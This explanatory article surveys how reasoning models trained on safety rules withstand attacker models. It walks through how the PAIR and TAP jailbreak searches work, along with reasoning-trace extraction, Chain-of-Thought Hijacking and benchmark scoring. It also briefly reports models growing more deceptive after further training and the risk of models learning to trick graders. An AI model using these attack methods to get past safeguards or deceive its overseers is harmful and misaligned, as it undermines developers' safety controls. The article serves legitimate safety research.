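# How reasoning models trained to reason over safety rules hold up against attacker models that refine their jailbreaks

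## What does it mean to attack a reasoning model with another model?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also used a second language model to write them. This attacker model disguises a harmful request, reads the target's reply, and rewrites the request until it succeeds or runs out of tries. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and most leading models since then write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI trains its own models to recall written safety rules and reason over them in that chain of thought, a method it calls deliberative alignment. How well this protects a model against an attacker model depends partly on the target, and partly on what the attacker can see, how many tries it gets, and who decides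 whether an attack has worked.

### Refusal training and its limits

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. At that stage, it will respond to a request for dangerous instructions by providing them. Developers then train it further to do what users ask but refuse some requests. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare replies, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model does much of the rating, using written principles.

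According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), under both methods developers use the safety rules only to label training examples, and the model has to infer the rules from the labels. It often does this badly, complying with some malicious prompts and refusing harmless ones, a fault known as overrefusal. Overrefusal matters for any claim about robustness, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless.

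Refusal training also leaves a model with the ability to answer harmful requests. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 models with public weights by training them on close to 1,500 harmful examples, while keeping their general abilities. A jailbreak is meant to achieve a similar result for one conversation without changing the model. Known techniques include role-play, replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, emotional appeals, and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts.

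A model's refusal of a plainly worded harmful request is therefore weak evidence that it will resist a disguised one. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks, treat these as two separate properties, and in their own experiments strong refusal of plain requests did not guarantee robustness to jailbreaks. The distinction also applies to frontier reasoning models, but the experimental finding may not, because the experiments used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

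### What a reasoning model does differently

Unlike an ordinary chat model, which starts answering immediately, a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, in which it breaks down the prompt and considers different ways to respond. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the difficulty of the problem. The amount of this work a model does before it answers is called its inference-time compute.

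Whoever sends the prompt can partly control how much the model reasons. OpenAI's interface has an effort setting that can turn reasoning off on some models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes a similar setting, although Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to switch reasoning off. If longer reasoning makes a model safer, an attacker with direct access to such an interface can often make the target less safe by lowering the setting. Results measured at high effort may therefore not hold against that attacker.

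### Who gets to see the reasoning trace

A provider can return the full trace, a summary of it, or only the answer. OpenAI hid the trace from the start. When o1 came out, the software developer Simon Willison described in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* how customers paid for reasoning tokens they could not see. In a version of OpenAI's developer guide written for GPT-5.5, the raw trace is still hidden, and developers get a summary only if they ask for one. In November 2026, after moving on to GPT-6 and its successors, OpenAI still argued for protecting exact reasoning traces in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

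Anthropic's policy is much the same. No setting returns Claude's raw reasoning trace, but developers can request a summary that a different model writes. The newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return no readable reasoning by default, and several of them may refuse prompts that try to get the reasoning written out in the answer. Google also releases only summaries, and only on request, though its guide covers Gemini models only up to 3.8, so what Gemini 4 returns is unclear.

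The Chinese company DeepSeek does the opposite and returns the full chain of thought in a separate field alongside the answer, with reasoning on by default, according to its *Thinking Mode*. Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machines can read everything it writes, even if its maker would rather hide it. A participant in the developer-forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* noted that OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to its trace.

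The main reason providers give for hiding traces is to prevent adversarial distillation, not jailbreaks. In adversarial distillation, an outsider trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs without permission, and may copy its abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts the copying of chains of thought among the most urgent forms. Hiding the trace also defends against jailbreaks, because an attacker can't study it to learn why a request failed.

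Attackers can sometimes extract reasoning that a model is meant to keep hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first observed in July 2026, whose operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking any encryption. OpenAI has since tightened its defences. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, relays the company's figures from an internal test, in which attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how well the trace is kept secret, not how often either model gives harmful answers.

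A summary falls somewhere in between. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Attackers would want those ideas as much as developers do, since the key idea behind a refusal is usually the reason for it. The exact trace is still more useful for some purposes. O'Shei recounts an OpenAI training experiment in which models that learned from exact traces did better on coding and security work than models that learned from summaries. That result doesn't show whether the extra detail helps with jailbreaking.

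O'Shei objects that hiding the trace hurts honest users, who pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Even a full trace may not show all of the model's reasoning. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra's performance also leaves less of its thinking visible.

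### Target, attacker model and judge

This kind of automated attack has three parts: a target model, an attacker model that writes the prompts, and a judge that rates how far each of the target's replies complies with the harmful request. The judge is usually a third model or a second copy of the attacker model. In the set-up that Panfilov and colleagues used, the attacker model starts with a description of its task and of the harmful behaviour it should elicit. Each round adds the prompt it tried, the target's reply and the judge's feedback to its context, which it uses to write the next prompt.

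Models with thorough safety training usually refuse to help attack another model, so earlier researchers tended to use attackers with weak safety training, such as Vicuna-13b, and Panfilov and colleagues first removed the refusals from their attackers. A weak result against a strong target can therefore mean that the target is robust, or that the attacker was bad at writing jailbreaks or refused to write them.

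A judge can steer the search while it runs, and it can decide afterwards how many attacks succeeded. The second job produces the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of individual attempts, on which the attack is judged to have succeeded. Panfilov and colleagues used the attacker model as the judge during the search and a neutral judge, which had no influence on the attack, to score the replies at the end. A judge that reads only the final answer can miss unsafe steps that came before it. In the agent systems that Mia and colleagues tested, a harmless final response sometimes followed unsafe planning, memory or tool use. A reasoning model might similarly work out the harmful material in its trace and then decline to give it in the answer. The attacker would get that material if the provider returned the trace in full, but it would harm nobody if the trace stayed hidden.

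Most of these attacks assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can send prompts and read the responses but cannot inspect the target's parameters, its internal activity, or the probabilities it assigns to each next token. An attacker with white-box access can inspect all of these and use them to compute an effective input directly. Black-box access is the realistic condition for commercial models because it is what ordinary customers have. It can still include the model's reasoning, which DeepSeek shows its customers along with the answer and Anthropic does not.

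Attacks also differ in whether they adapt to the target's replies. A static attack applies a fixed prompt or transformation. Two examples from the survey by Mia and colleagues are ArtPrompt, which hides sensitive words in pictures made of keyboard characters, and CodeAttack, which rewrites the request as a piece of code to complete. A developer who knows about such an attack can train a model to recognize it, and the model will tend to keep recognizing it. An adaptive attack changes its prompts in response to what the target does. Examples are PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which improves prompts in several parallel chains, and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which branches each prompt into variants and drops the weak ones. Both are single-turn attacks, meaning that the attacker model keeps a record of its failed prompts but the target receives each new prompt without that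 history. The target therefore can't take into account that the same user has already made the request a dozen times.

Researchers need a common set of harmful requests to compare target models, and three sets recur in this literature. AdvBench, released by Zou and colleagues in 2023, contains about 500 short, blunt harmful instructions. HarmBench, released by Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, is a standardised set of harmful behaviours with a judge whose verdicts agree well with human ones. Panfilov and colleagues used its first 50 behaviours for their main comparison. StrongREJECT, released by Souly and colleagues in 2024, pairs forbidden questions with a grader that scores how useful a reply would be to someone with bad intentions, so a model that stops refusing but produces nonsense does not count as fully broken. OpenAI used StrongREJECT to report o1's resistance to jailbreaks.

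### Two opposing expectations

OpenAI argues that reasoning helps because a model that must respond instantly has no time to work through a complicated or borderline request. Many jailbreaks disguise what a request is asking for, and a model that reasons first can work this out before answering. In OpenAI's example, a user scrambled a request with a simple letter-substitution cipher and surrounded it with instructions meant to get o1 to comply. In its reasoning trace, o1 decoded the text, identified it as a request for help evading the police, noted that the encoding looked like an attempt to get around the rules, went through the relevant policy and refused.

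The example is striking, but it is a single case chosen by the developer, and the attack is static, meaning the user did not revise it in response to the refusal. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide broader support in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, where they let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer under a variety of attacks. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the reasoning grew, with no training against those particular attacks. The paper also reports important exceptions.

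Reasoning might instead help the attacker. A bare refusal gives an attacker model almost no information, but a reasoning trace can show which phrase the target flagged, which rule it applied and how close it came to complying. An attacker that rewrites its prompts after every failure can use all of that. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, argue that the favourable results assume, without saying so, that the attacker cannot see the intermediate steps. They find that when those steps are accessible, more reasoning consistently makes a model less robust, which they call an inverse scaling law.

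Hiding the trace would not remove the concern entirely. Wu and Xiang point out that some attacks extract hidden reasoning and that some models call outside tools while reasoning. An attacker can also try to steer reasoning it never sees. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, a method in the survey by Mia and colleagues, leads the target through a long stretch of harmless reasoning, which makes it less likely to refuse what follows.

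The two expectations could both hold. Longer reasoning could protect a model whose reasoning trace is hidden but expose one whose trace is public, and it could stop a fixed disguise but do little against an attacker that keeps changing it. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to vary the reasoning while keeping the rest of the model the same. Comparisons between commercial models rarely allow that, because a newer reasoning model usually also differs from its predecessor in general ability and safety training. The difference in ability matters because Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets tend to be harder to jailbreak.

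## How are models trained to reason over safety rules, and what did their makers measure?

OpenAI described a training method called deliberative alignment in a December 2024 paper by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues. A model first learns to imitate examples of reasoning that apply OpenAI's written safety rules, called the safety specification. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answers that follow those rules. No person writes the reasoning or answers used in training.

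### From written rules to trained reasoning

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. It also needs prompts sorted by safety category, such as self-harm or extremism, and rules for each category. The rules set out when the model should comply, when it should refuse, and when it should give a limited but useful reply, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. For example, a safe completion for someone who mentions self-harm would be a sympathetic response with no information about methods.

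To produce training examples, the developers give the helpful-only model a prompt and the relevant rules. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and because it can see the rules, its reasoning tends to cite them. Another language model with access to the rules acts as a judge and scores the results, and the developers keep the high-scoring ones.

They then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the request, the reasoning that cites the rules, and the answer. The model can no longer see the rules, so it has to remember them to write this reasoning well. This technique is called context distillation. It explains how o1 could go through the policy on illicit behaviour when a user sent it a request in cipher, even though the policy wasn't in the conversation.

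In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answers more safety prompts, the judge scores the answers against the rules, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This lets the model find ways of reasoning that lead to better answers than the examples used in supervised training, which can only teach it to imitate those examples.

Guan and colleagues argue that not needing human-written answers will become a bigger advantage as models become more capable, because fewer people will be qualified to judge the models' answers and methods that depend on human labels will get harder to scale. They would rather use human experts to evaluate the finished model.

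### What the judge sees

When filtering training examples, the judge reads the reasoning trace as well as the answer, to select reasoning that applies the rules correctly. It doesn't see the trace during reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for safe-looking reasoning could learn to write reassuring traces regardless of what it then did.

*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that used this recipe to discourage models from secretly pursuing their own goals. The researchers rewarded only the model's actions, again because grading the reasoning risks teaching a model to trick the grader. Supervised training still shapes the reasoning, because the model learns to imitate the whole example.

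OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded reasoning traces in some reinforcement learning runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It analyzed the effects and found no clear loss in how well people can monitor those models through their traces, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Training a model to cite its rules also makes its visible reasoning more useful to an attacker. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues accept that explicit safety reasoning makes models much more robust, but warn that showing this reasoning reveals the model's safety logic to attackers. They try to train the benefits into the model's parameters so that it doesn't have to write out the reasoning.

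### How this differs from a constitution

OpenAI's deliberative alignment has a lot in common with Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Both use written rules and an AI judge in place of most human ratings. In the original version of Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own replies against a written principle and rewrites them, and developers train it on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of replies according to the principles, and its preferences supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up OpenAI's method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought".

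Deliberative alignment differs from Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly in its training data, which includes reasoning that states the safety rules and applies them to a case. OpenAI points out that the other two methods don't put the rules themselves into the training data.

OpenAI also distinguishes its method from Self-Refine, in which a model uses extra computation when answering to draft, criticise and revise its answer. Self-Refine follows a fixed routine, and the model has not learned any safety rules to check its draft against.

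These contrasts date from 2024, when OpenAI's comparison model from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no separate reasoning stage, unlike current Claude models.

### Which models have had this training

OpenAI says it used deliberative alignment on its o-series, which includes o1 and o3. It also names the method in the system card (safety report) it published with gpt-oss, its open-weight model from August 2025. Outside researchers can therefore study the method on a model they run themselves.

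For GPT-5, also released in August 2025, OpenAI extended deliberative alignment with safe-completion training. This method keeps the two stages but trains the model to help as much as it can within the safety limits, whereas earlier training concentrated on deciding whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI introduced it mainly for dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both harmless and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports results under the heading of safe completions, so the GPT-6 models' training probably derives from the same approach, but that heading is weaker evidence than the explicit statements about o1, o3 and gpt-oss.

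### What OpenAI measured on o1

Guan and colleagues compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured jailbreak resistance on StrongREJECT and overrefusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and answered more of the harmless prompts.

o1 improved on both tests, so it must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on these two sets of prompts. A model that had simply started refusing more requests of every kind should have done worse on XSTest.

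The comparison can't show that deliberative alignment was responsible, because o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o and had time to think. To examine the training itself, the researchers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Versions trained with safety data in only one of the two stages generally did better than a version without safety training but worse than the full method. The researchers interpret this to mean that supervised training gives the model a strong starting point for safety reasoning, which reinforcement learning then refines. These results are better evidence for the method than the comparison with GPT-4o, but they don't establish whether the reasoning over rules was essential or whether the same amount of safety training in another form would have worked as well. Independent training comparisons have since examined that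 question. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a later study of the method, attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model.

The researchers also tested whether the training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of attack. They left encoded and non-English prompts out of the safety data, and the resulting model handled such prompts about as well as one trained on them. This fits the idea that the model learned rules, since a rule against helping with a crime applies in any language or code. A model that had only memorised the look of typical jailbreaks should have done worse. The experiment shows that o1's training generalised to new disguises, but it did not test o1 against an attacker model that rewrites its prompts in response to refusals to find a disguise that works.

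### How goodness@0.1 works

OpenAI reported o1's StrongREJECT results as goodness@0.1, which measures how safe the model's replies are to the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best against it for each harmful request. A score of 1 means that the model replied safely to all of these techniques, and a score of 0 means that all of them worked.

Suppose a benchmark tests two harmful requests with 20 jailbreak techniques each, and each reply scores 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. The model replies safely to 19 of the 20 techniques on request A and to all 20 on request B. The plain average over all 40 replies is 0.975. Goodness@0.1 counts only the two most effective techniques on each request, so request A scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, request B scores 1, and the average is 0.75.

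The stricter measure makes sense because many published jailbreaks are weak. When Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT grader against human judgement in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), they first planned to attack GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and found that few of their jailbreaks were effective against any of these. A plain average over such techniques would make almost any model look good. (The human check itself used 17 techniques on 60 of the forbidden prompts. Five people rated each reply, and the researchers took the median rating as correct.)

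Goodness@0.1 still understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. In the example, someone who tried all 20 techniques on request A would get the harmful answer, so the attack success rate per request would be 50% (one of the two requests). The measure also uses a fixed set of techniques, whereas an attacker like PAIR would keep writing new prompts after the first 20 had failed.

### The system cards, from o1 to GPT-6.2

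When OpenAI announced o1-preview, the first public version of o1, in September 2024, it reported that the model scored 84 out of 100 on one of its hardest jailbreak tests, compared with 22 for GPT-4o. The test, StrongREJECT, used attack prompts fixed in advance and was scored by goodness@0.1.

The card for the full o1 model, published that December, added jailbreaks that OpenAI had collected from ChatGPT users and from red-teamers, people whom developers recruit to attack their models. People had refined some of these prompts by trial and error against earlier models, but the prompts stayed fixed when tested on o1, as the academic ones did.

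The same card does include one test in which attackers could adapt. In an online arena run by the security company Gray Swan, people tried to jailbreak o1 and GPT-4o. Attackers seeking harmful text succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, and those seeking malicious code succeeded slightly less often. All success rates were below 10%. OpenAI reviewed the results and found that o1 tended to give longer answers to general safety questions, which the automatic grader had counted as violations. Even so, o1's large advantage on StrongREJECT did not appear when people could respond to its refusals. This is the most relevant result on iterative refinement in the early cards, although the attackers were people, not models.

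For the April 2025 system card on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI went back to testing with fixed prompts, taken from StrongREJECT and from human red-teaming. It found the two models roughly level with o1. Since o1 had already scored close to the maximum, these tests could hardly have shown any improvement.

For the August 2025 releases of GPT-5 and gpt-oss, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its ordinary refusal tests and reported the share of safe replies for each category of harm. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe replies at least 99% of the time in every category, and gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini. GPT-4o scored 22 out of 100 by goodness@0.1 but over 90% on the new test, so o1-preview's 84 and GPT-5's 99 can't be compared directly. These attack prompts were fixed too, and human testers who could adapt theirs again had more success. The UK's AI Security Institute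 found several jailbreaks that got past GPT-5's trained refusals, though OpenAI's separate monitoring system flagged the resulting answers.

The 2026 cards cover longer attacks more fully. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September, reports static jailbreak evaluations separately from multi-turn ones, in which the attack spans several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, also includes a multi-turn evaluation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a jailbreak section but no separate multi-turn one. Multi-turn tests are not necessarily adaptive, because the tester can write all the messages beforehand and send them in order regardless of the model's replies. Such a test checks whether the model loses track of a harmful purpose over a conversation. A multi-turn test covers iterative refinement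 only if each new message depends on the last reply.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. It bases this on offline tests and on a programme in which internal and external testers look for jailbreaks and the company fixes what they find. These testers can adapt to the model, so the programme is closer than a fixed benchmark to attacks that are refined over repeated attempts. But its results are harder to compare across models, because the testers, the time they had and the fixes differ between releases. OpenAI also credits new robustness training for the improvement, so we can't tell from the gain how much the original deliberative alignment contributed.

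Jailbreak resistance has not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

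SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that refusals can depend heavily on safeguards outside the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with OpenAI's system-level biological classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous material, switched off. Without them, an early version rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI and received an updated version that refused every request. The versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout.

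SecureBio's benchmark measures whether models refuse a set of requests, not whether they resist an attacker that rewrites them. It still matters for the jailbreak results because someone who tests only the finished product could credit the model's reasoning with refusals that came from a classifier. The benchmark also shows that refusals can weaken from one version to the next in this line of models, and that OpenAI can restore them within days of learning about the problem.

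### Objections to the method

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz objects that the jailbreaks OpenAI tested were designed for models without this training. Attackers had not yet had a chance to adapt to o1's reasoning, so its high scores could partly reflect how new the defence was. Mowshowitz still expects the method to work well against most existing jailbreaks, and adds that OpenAI's researchers were fully aware of the problem. OpenAI's tests with unfamiliar encodings and languages partly address the objection. Attacks developed against the reasoning model itself would be a better test, and the Gray Swan result suggests that o1's advantage may be much smaller against them.

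Mowshowitz also worries that, because a model helps to produce and grade its own training data, an early mistake could grow during training. People check the finished model's answers, but only outside the training loop, and they can catch only mistakes they can recognise. This is probably a smaller worry for jailbreaks than for the deceptive behaviour Mowshowitz mainly has in mind, because a person can usually tell whether a reply contains dangerous instructions. The judge and the model could still both miss a certain kind of harmful answer. Training would then not teach the model to avoid it, and an attacker that tries enough variations may find it.

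Mowshowitz also doubts that obeying written rules amounts to good values. A commenter on the essay asks what a model should do when two rules conflict or when an action has only a small chance of breaking one. Jailbreaks often exploit this uncertainty by presenting a harmful request as a borderline case. OpenAI would reply that its rules now go beyond a simple choice between complying and refusing, and that a model able to reason about them can handle borderline cases better than one that reacts to surface features of a request.

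In *STAIR* (2025), a team reproduced deliberative alignment as closely as it could on open models built to imitate o1. Before training, most of these models could not resist even plainly harmful requests. The team combined safety policies generated by o1-preview with 25,000 safety-related prompts and trained the models on responses that successfully refused. The models then refused more plain requests but stayed vulnerable to jailbreaks. The team suggests three possible reasons: the models reasoned poorly, the training data was too simple, or the reinforcement learning stage, which the team's version left out, was important. Any of these would be compatible with OpenAI's results, and would mean that teaching a model to reason about rules is not enough by itself.

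*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that having open models refer to extensive safety codes improved their harmlessness only inconsistently and made them less helpful. Training on simple rules illustrated with cases produced safer behaviour that generalised better, apparently because the models followed narrowly listed rules less rigidly. The open models typically lack advanced reasoning abilities, so the finding may not apply to o3 or GPT-6, which should be better at interpreting a long document. The finding may still explain some successful jailbreaks, since an attacker can look for a harmful request that no rule clearly covers.

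Some evidence also suggests that later training can weaken the effect. In the experiment that used deliberative alignment against scheming, researchers trained a model further on performance alone after its safety training. The model became more deceptive again and referred to the safety specification less often, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The experiment measured deception, not jailbreaks, but a developer that keeps training a model for coding or research after its safety training would have reason to retest its jailbreak resistance.

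## How do PAIR and TAP search for a jailbreak, and how is success counted?

Most of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system cards use fixed prompts, whereas PAIR and TAP adapt their prompts to the target. Researchers introduced both methods in 2023, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model, and still use them to compare targets. The reported success rates depend on the target, the number of prompts the attacker may send, and how the judge scores the replies.

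### How PAIR works

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presented PAIR as a way to find jailbreaks with less human effort and fewer queries. Writing jailbreaks by hand took time and ingenuity. White-box methods such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which adds a computed and usually meaningless string to the request, automated this but used about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR often needed fewer than twenty, and its prompts read like ordinary language.

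PAIR starts with a goal, an attacker model, a target, a judge and a limit on the number of rounds. The attacker model has instructions that describe its task and the goal, and an empty history. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt, together with a short assessment of how it improves on earlier ones.
2. The target replies to that prompt without seeing any of the earlier ones.
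3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply, and scores them 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. If the score is 1, the search stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker model's history, and the next round begins.

Suppose the attacker model has the harmless goal of getting a target model to answer 42 when asked for 19 + 22, which is 41. It first asks for the sum, the target replies 41, and the judge scores this 0. The attacker model then proposes a game in which every total goes up by one. The target replies that the game's answer would be 42 but the real sum is 41, and the judge again gives 0. This second failure is more useful than the first because it shows that the target will write 42 in a game but adds a correction. The attacker model can now try to remove the correction. If its third prompt gets 42 without a correction, the search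 ends after three queries.

Each run of this loop is called a chain. PAIR runs several chains in parallel, and no information passes between them. Chao and colleagues used 30 chains of at most three rounds each. They had also tried chains of up to 12 rounds, where most successes came on the first or second query. In chains of more than 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker model began repeating itself.

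Against the models of the time, PAIR worked mainly by trying many different openings, with a little refinement afterwards. Refinement might matter more if the target resists the obvious openings, which would be a reason to use fewer, longer chains of refinement against reasoning models.

The success rate also depended on the attacker model. Chao and colleagues jailbroke the open model Vicuna-13B on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with a second copy of Vicuna, and 69% with GPT-3.5, the largest of the three. They suspected that GPT-3.5 was held back by its safety training and was worse at keeping to the required output format. Having the attacker reason about its failures helped a little. In a separate test, dropping the written assessments lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%.

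### How TAP branches and prunes

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) built TAP, presented in *Tree of Attacks*, to fix two weaknesses they saw in PAIR. PAIR's chains all start from the same history, so many of the first prompts used nearly identical strategies. The prompts also tended to drift until they were no longer requests for what the attacker wanted.

TAP arranges its prompts in a tree. Besides the goal and the three models, it takes a branching factor (how many variants the attacker model writes of each prompt), a width (how many prompts survive each round) and a depth (the maximum number of rounds). A round goes as follows:

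1. The attacker model writes several variants of every surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model deletes the variants that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request. The target never sees these.
3. The target replies to each remaining variant, and the evaluator, now acting as the judge, scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If more prompts remain than the width allows, TAP keeps the highest-scoring ones, each with its own history, and deletes the rest.

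In the arithmetic example, the relevance check in step 2 would delete a variant that asks for 20 + 22, because the target's answer of 42 would be correct but for a different question. The pruning in step 4 would keep a prompt that got "42 in the game, but really 41" ahead of one that got only 41. This requires a graded score, since a yes-or-no score would be the same for both failures.

Mehrotra and colleagues separately removed branching and the relevance check from TAP to see what each contributes, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full version of TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though they ran that version 40 times per request to make up for its smaller number of prompts. Without the relevance check, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4.

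Deleting irrelevant prompts raises the success rate because they would otherwise take up the limited places in the tree and could push out all the relevant ones. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that once a prompt had drifted off topic, the next one was more likely to drift too.

### How large is the query budget?

The query budget is the maximum number of prompts the attacker may send to the target for one request. For PAIR, it is the number of chains times the number of rounds, so 30 chains of 3 rounds allow 90 queries, and 8 chains of 12 rounds allow 96.

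TAP's query budget is the sum of the queries in each round. With depth 3, width 4 and branching factor 3, the original request produces 3 variants in the first round. All 3 fit within the width, so they produce 9 in the second. TAP keeps the best 4 of those, which produce 12 in the third. The budget is 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries, a quarter of the budget for the 8 PAIR chains. Results for PAIR and TAP at these settings therefore reflect a difference in query budget as well as in algorithm.

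Mehrotra and colleagues used a much bigger tree, with depth 10, width 10 and branching factor 4. They give the maximum as 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 queries, but counting round by round gives 4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340, because the tree takes two rounds to reach its full width. Most searches stopped long before that. The average was under 30 queries for seven of the nine targets, but 116 for Claude 3 Opus.

Chao and colleagues average the number of queries over successful attacks only, while Mehrotra and colleagues include failures, so their published averages are not directly comparable. Suppose an attack with a budget of 90 queries per request succeeds on five requests after 10 queries each and fails on five others after using the full budget. The average is 10 queries by the first method and 50 by the second.

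The query budget also leaves out calls to the attacker model and the judge. TAP's evaluator screens every variant before it reaches the target, so TAP saves queries to the target partly by adding calls to the evaluator. Even so, a full TAP search with GPT-4 as the evaluator cost less than $3 per request against the commercial models of the time. PAIR cost about 3 cents per request against Vicuna.

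### The original results

The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. The first column of results comes from Chao and colleagues, who used 100 requests, with Mixtral as the attacker model and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard as the judge. The other two columns come from Mehrotra and colleagues, who used 50 requests, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge.

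| Target | PAIR, 100 requests | PAIR, 50 requests | TAP, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | – | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | – | 78% | 94% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 81% | 96% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 24% | 60% |

(Chao and colleagues label their 48% result "GPT-4", but the version they attacked was a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, so it belongs in that row.)

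These figures are dated, since none of the targets was a reasoning model, but they show how much a model's apparent robustness can depend on the attack. Claude 3 Opus resisted 76% of requests under PAIR but only 40% under TAP, which used the same attacker model and judge but more queries. The same could happen with a reasoning model, so a low success rate for PAIR doesn't rule out a higher one for a better search.

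TAP had a 94% success rate against GPT-4o, the model OpenAI used as the baseline for o1's gains. A model could therefore do better than GPT-4o and still be jailbroken often.

### What changes when the target reasons

The algorithms work unchanged on reasoning models, but the code around them has to allow longer outputs. Both original studies cut off the target's output at 150 tokens. If that limit covered a reasoning trace too, the judge would often get a fragment of reasoning and no answer. If a trace averages 2,000 tokens and an answer 150, a budget of 96 queries produces about 206,000 tokens of output, compared with 14,400 for a model that answers immediately. The extra output gives researchers a reason to use smaller query budgets on reasoning models, which makes those models look safer than they would at the 2023 budgets.

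The code must also separate the trace from the answer. In the arithmetic example, a target might write in its trace that the user seems to want 42, then answer 41. A judge that searched the whole output for "42" would wrongly count this as a success. A judge that searched it for refusal phrases could make the opposite mistake, recording a failure when the target considered refusing in its trace but then complied.

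In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) mainly present a training method for open reasoning models, in which a copy of the model that is given refusal guidelines teaches a copy that isn't. To test the result, they ran PAIR and TAP on 100 harmful requests, adapting both attacks to pass only the target's final answer to the attacker model and the judge. They found that long reasoning traces can overflow the attacker model's context or distract it, and make judging more expensive and less accurate.

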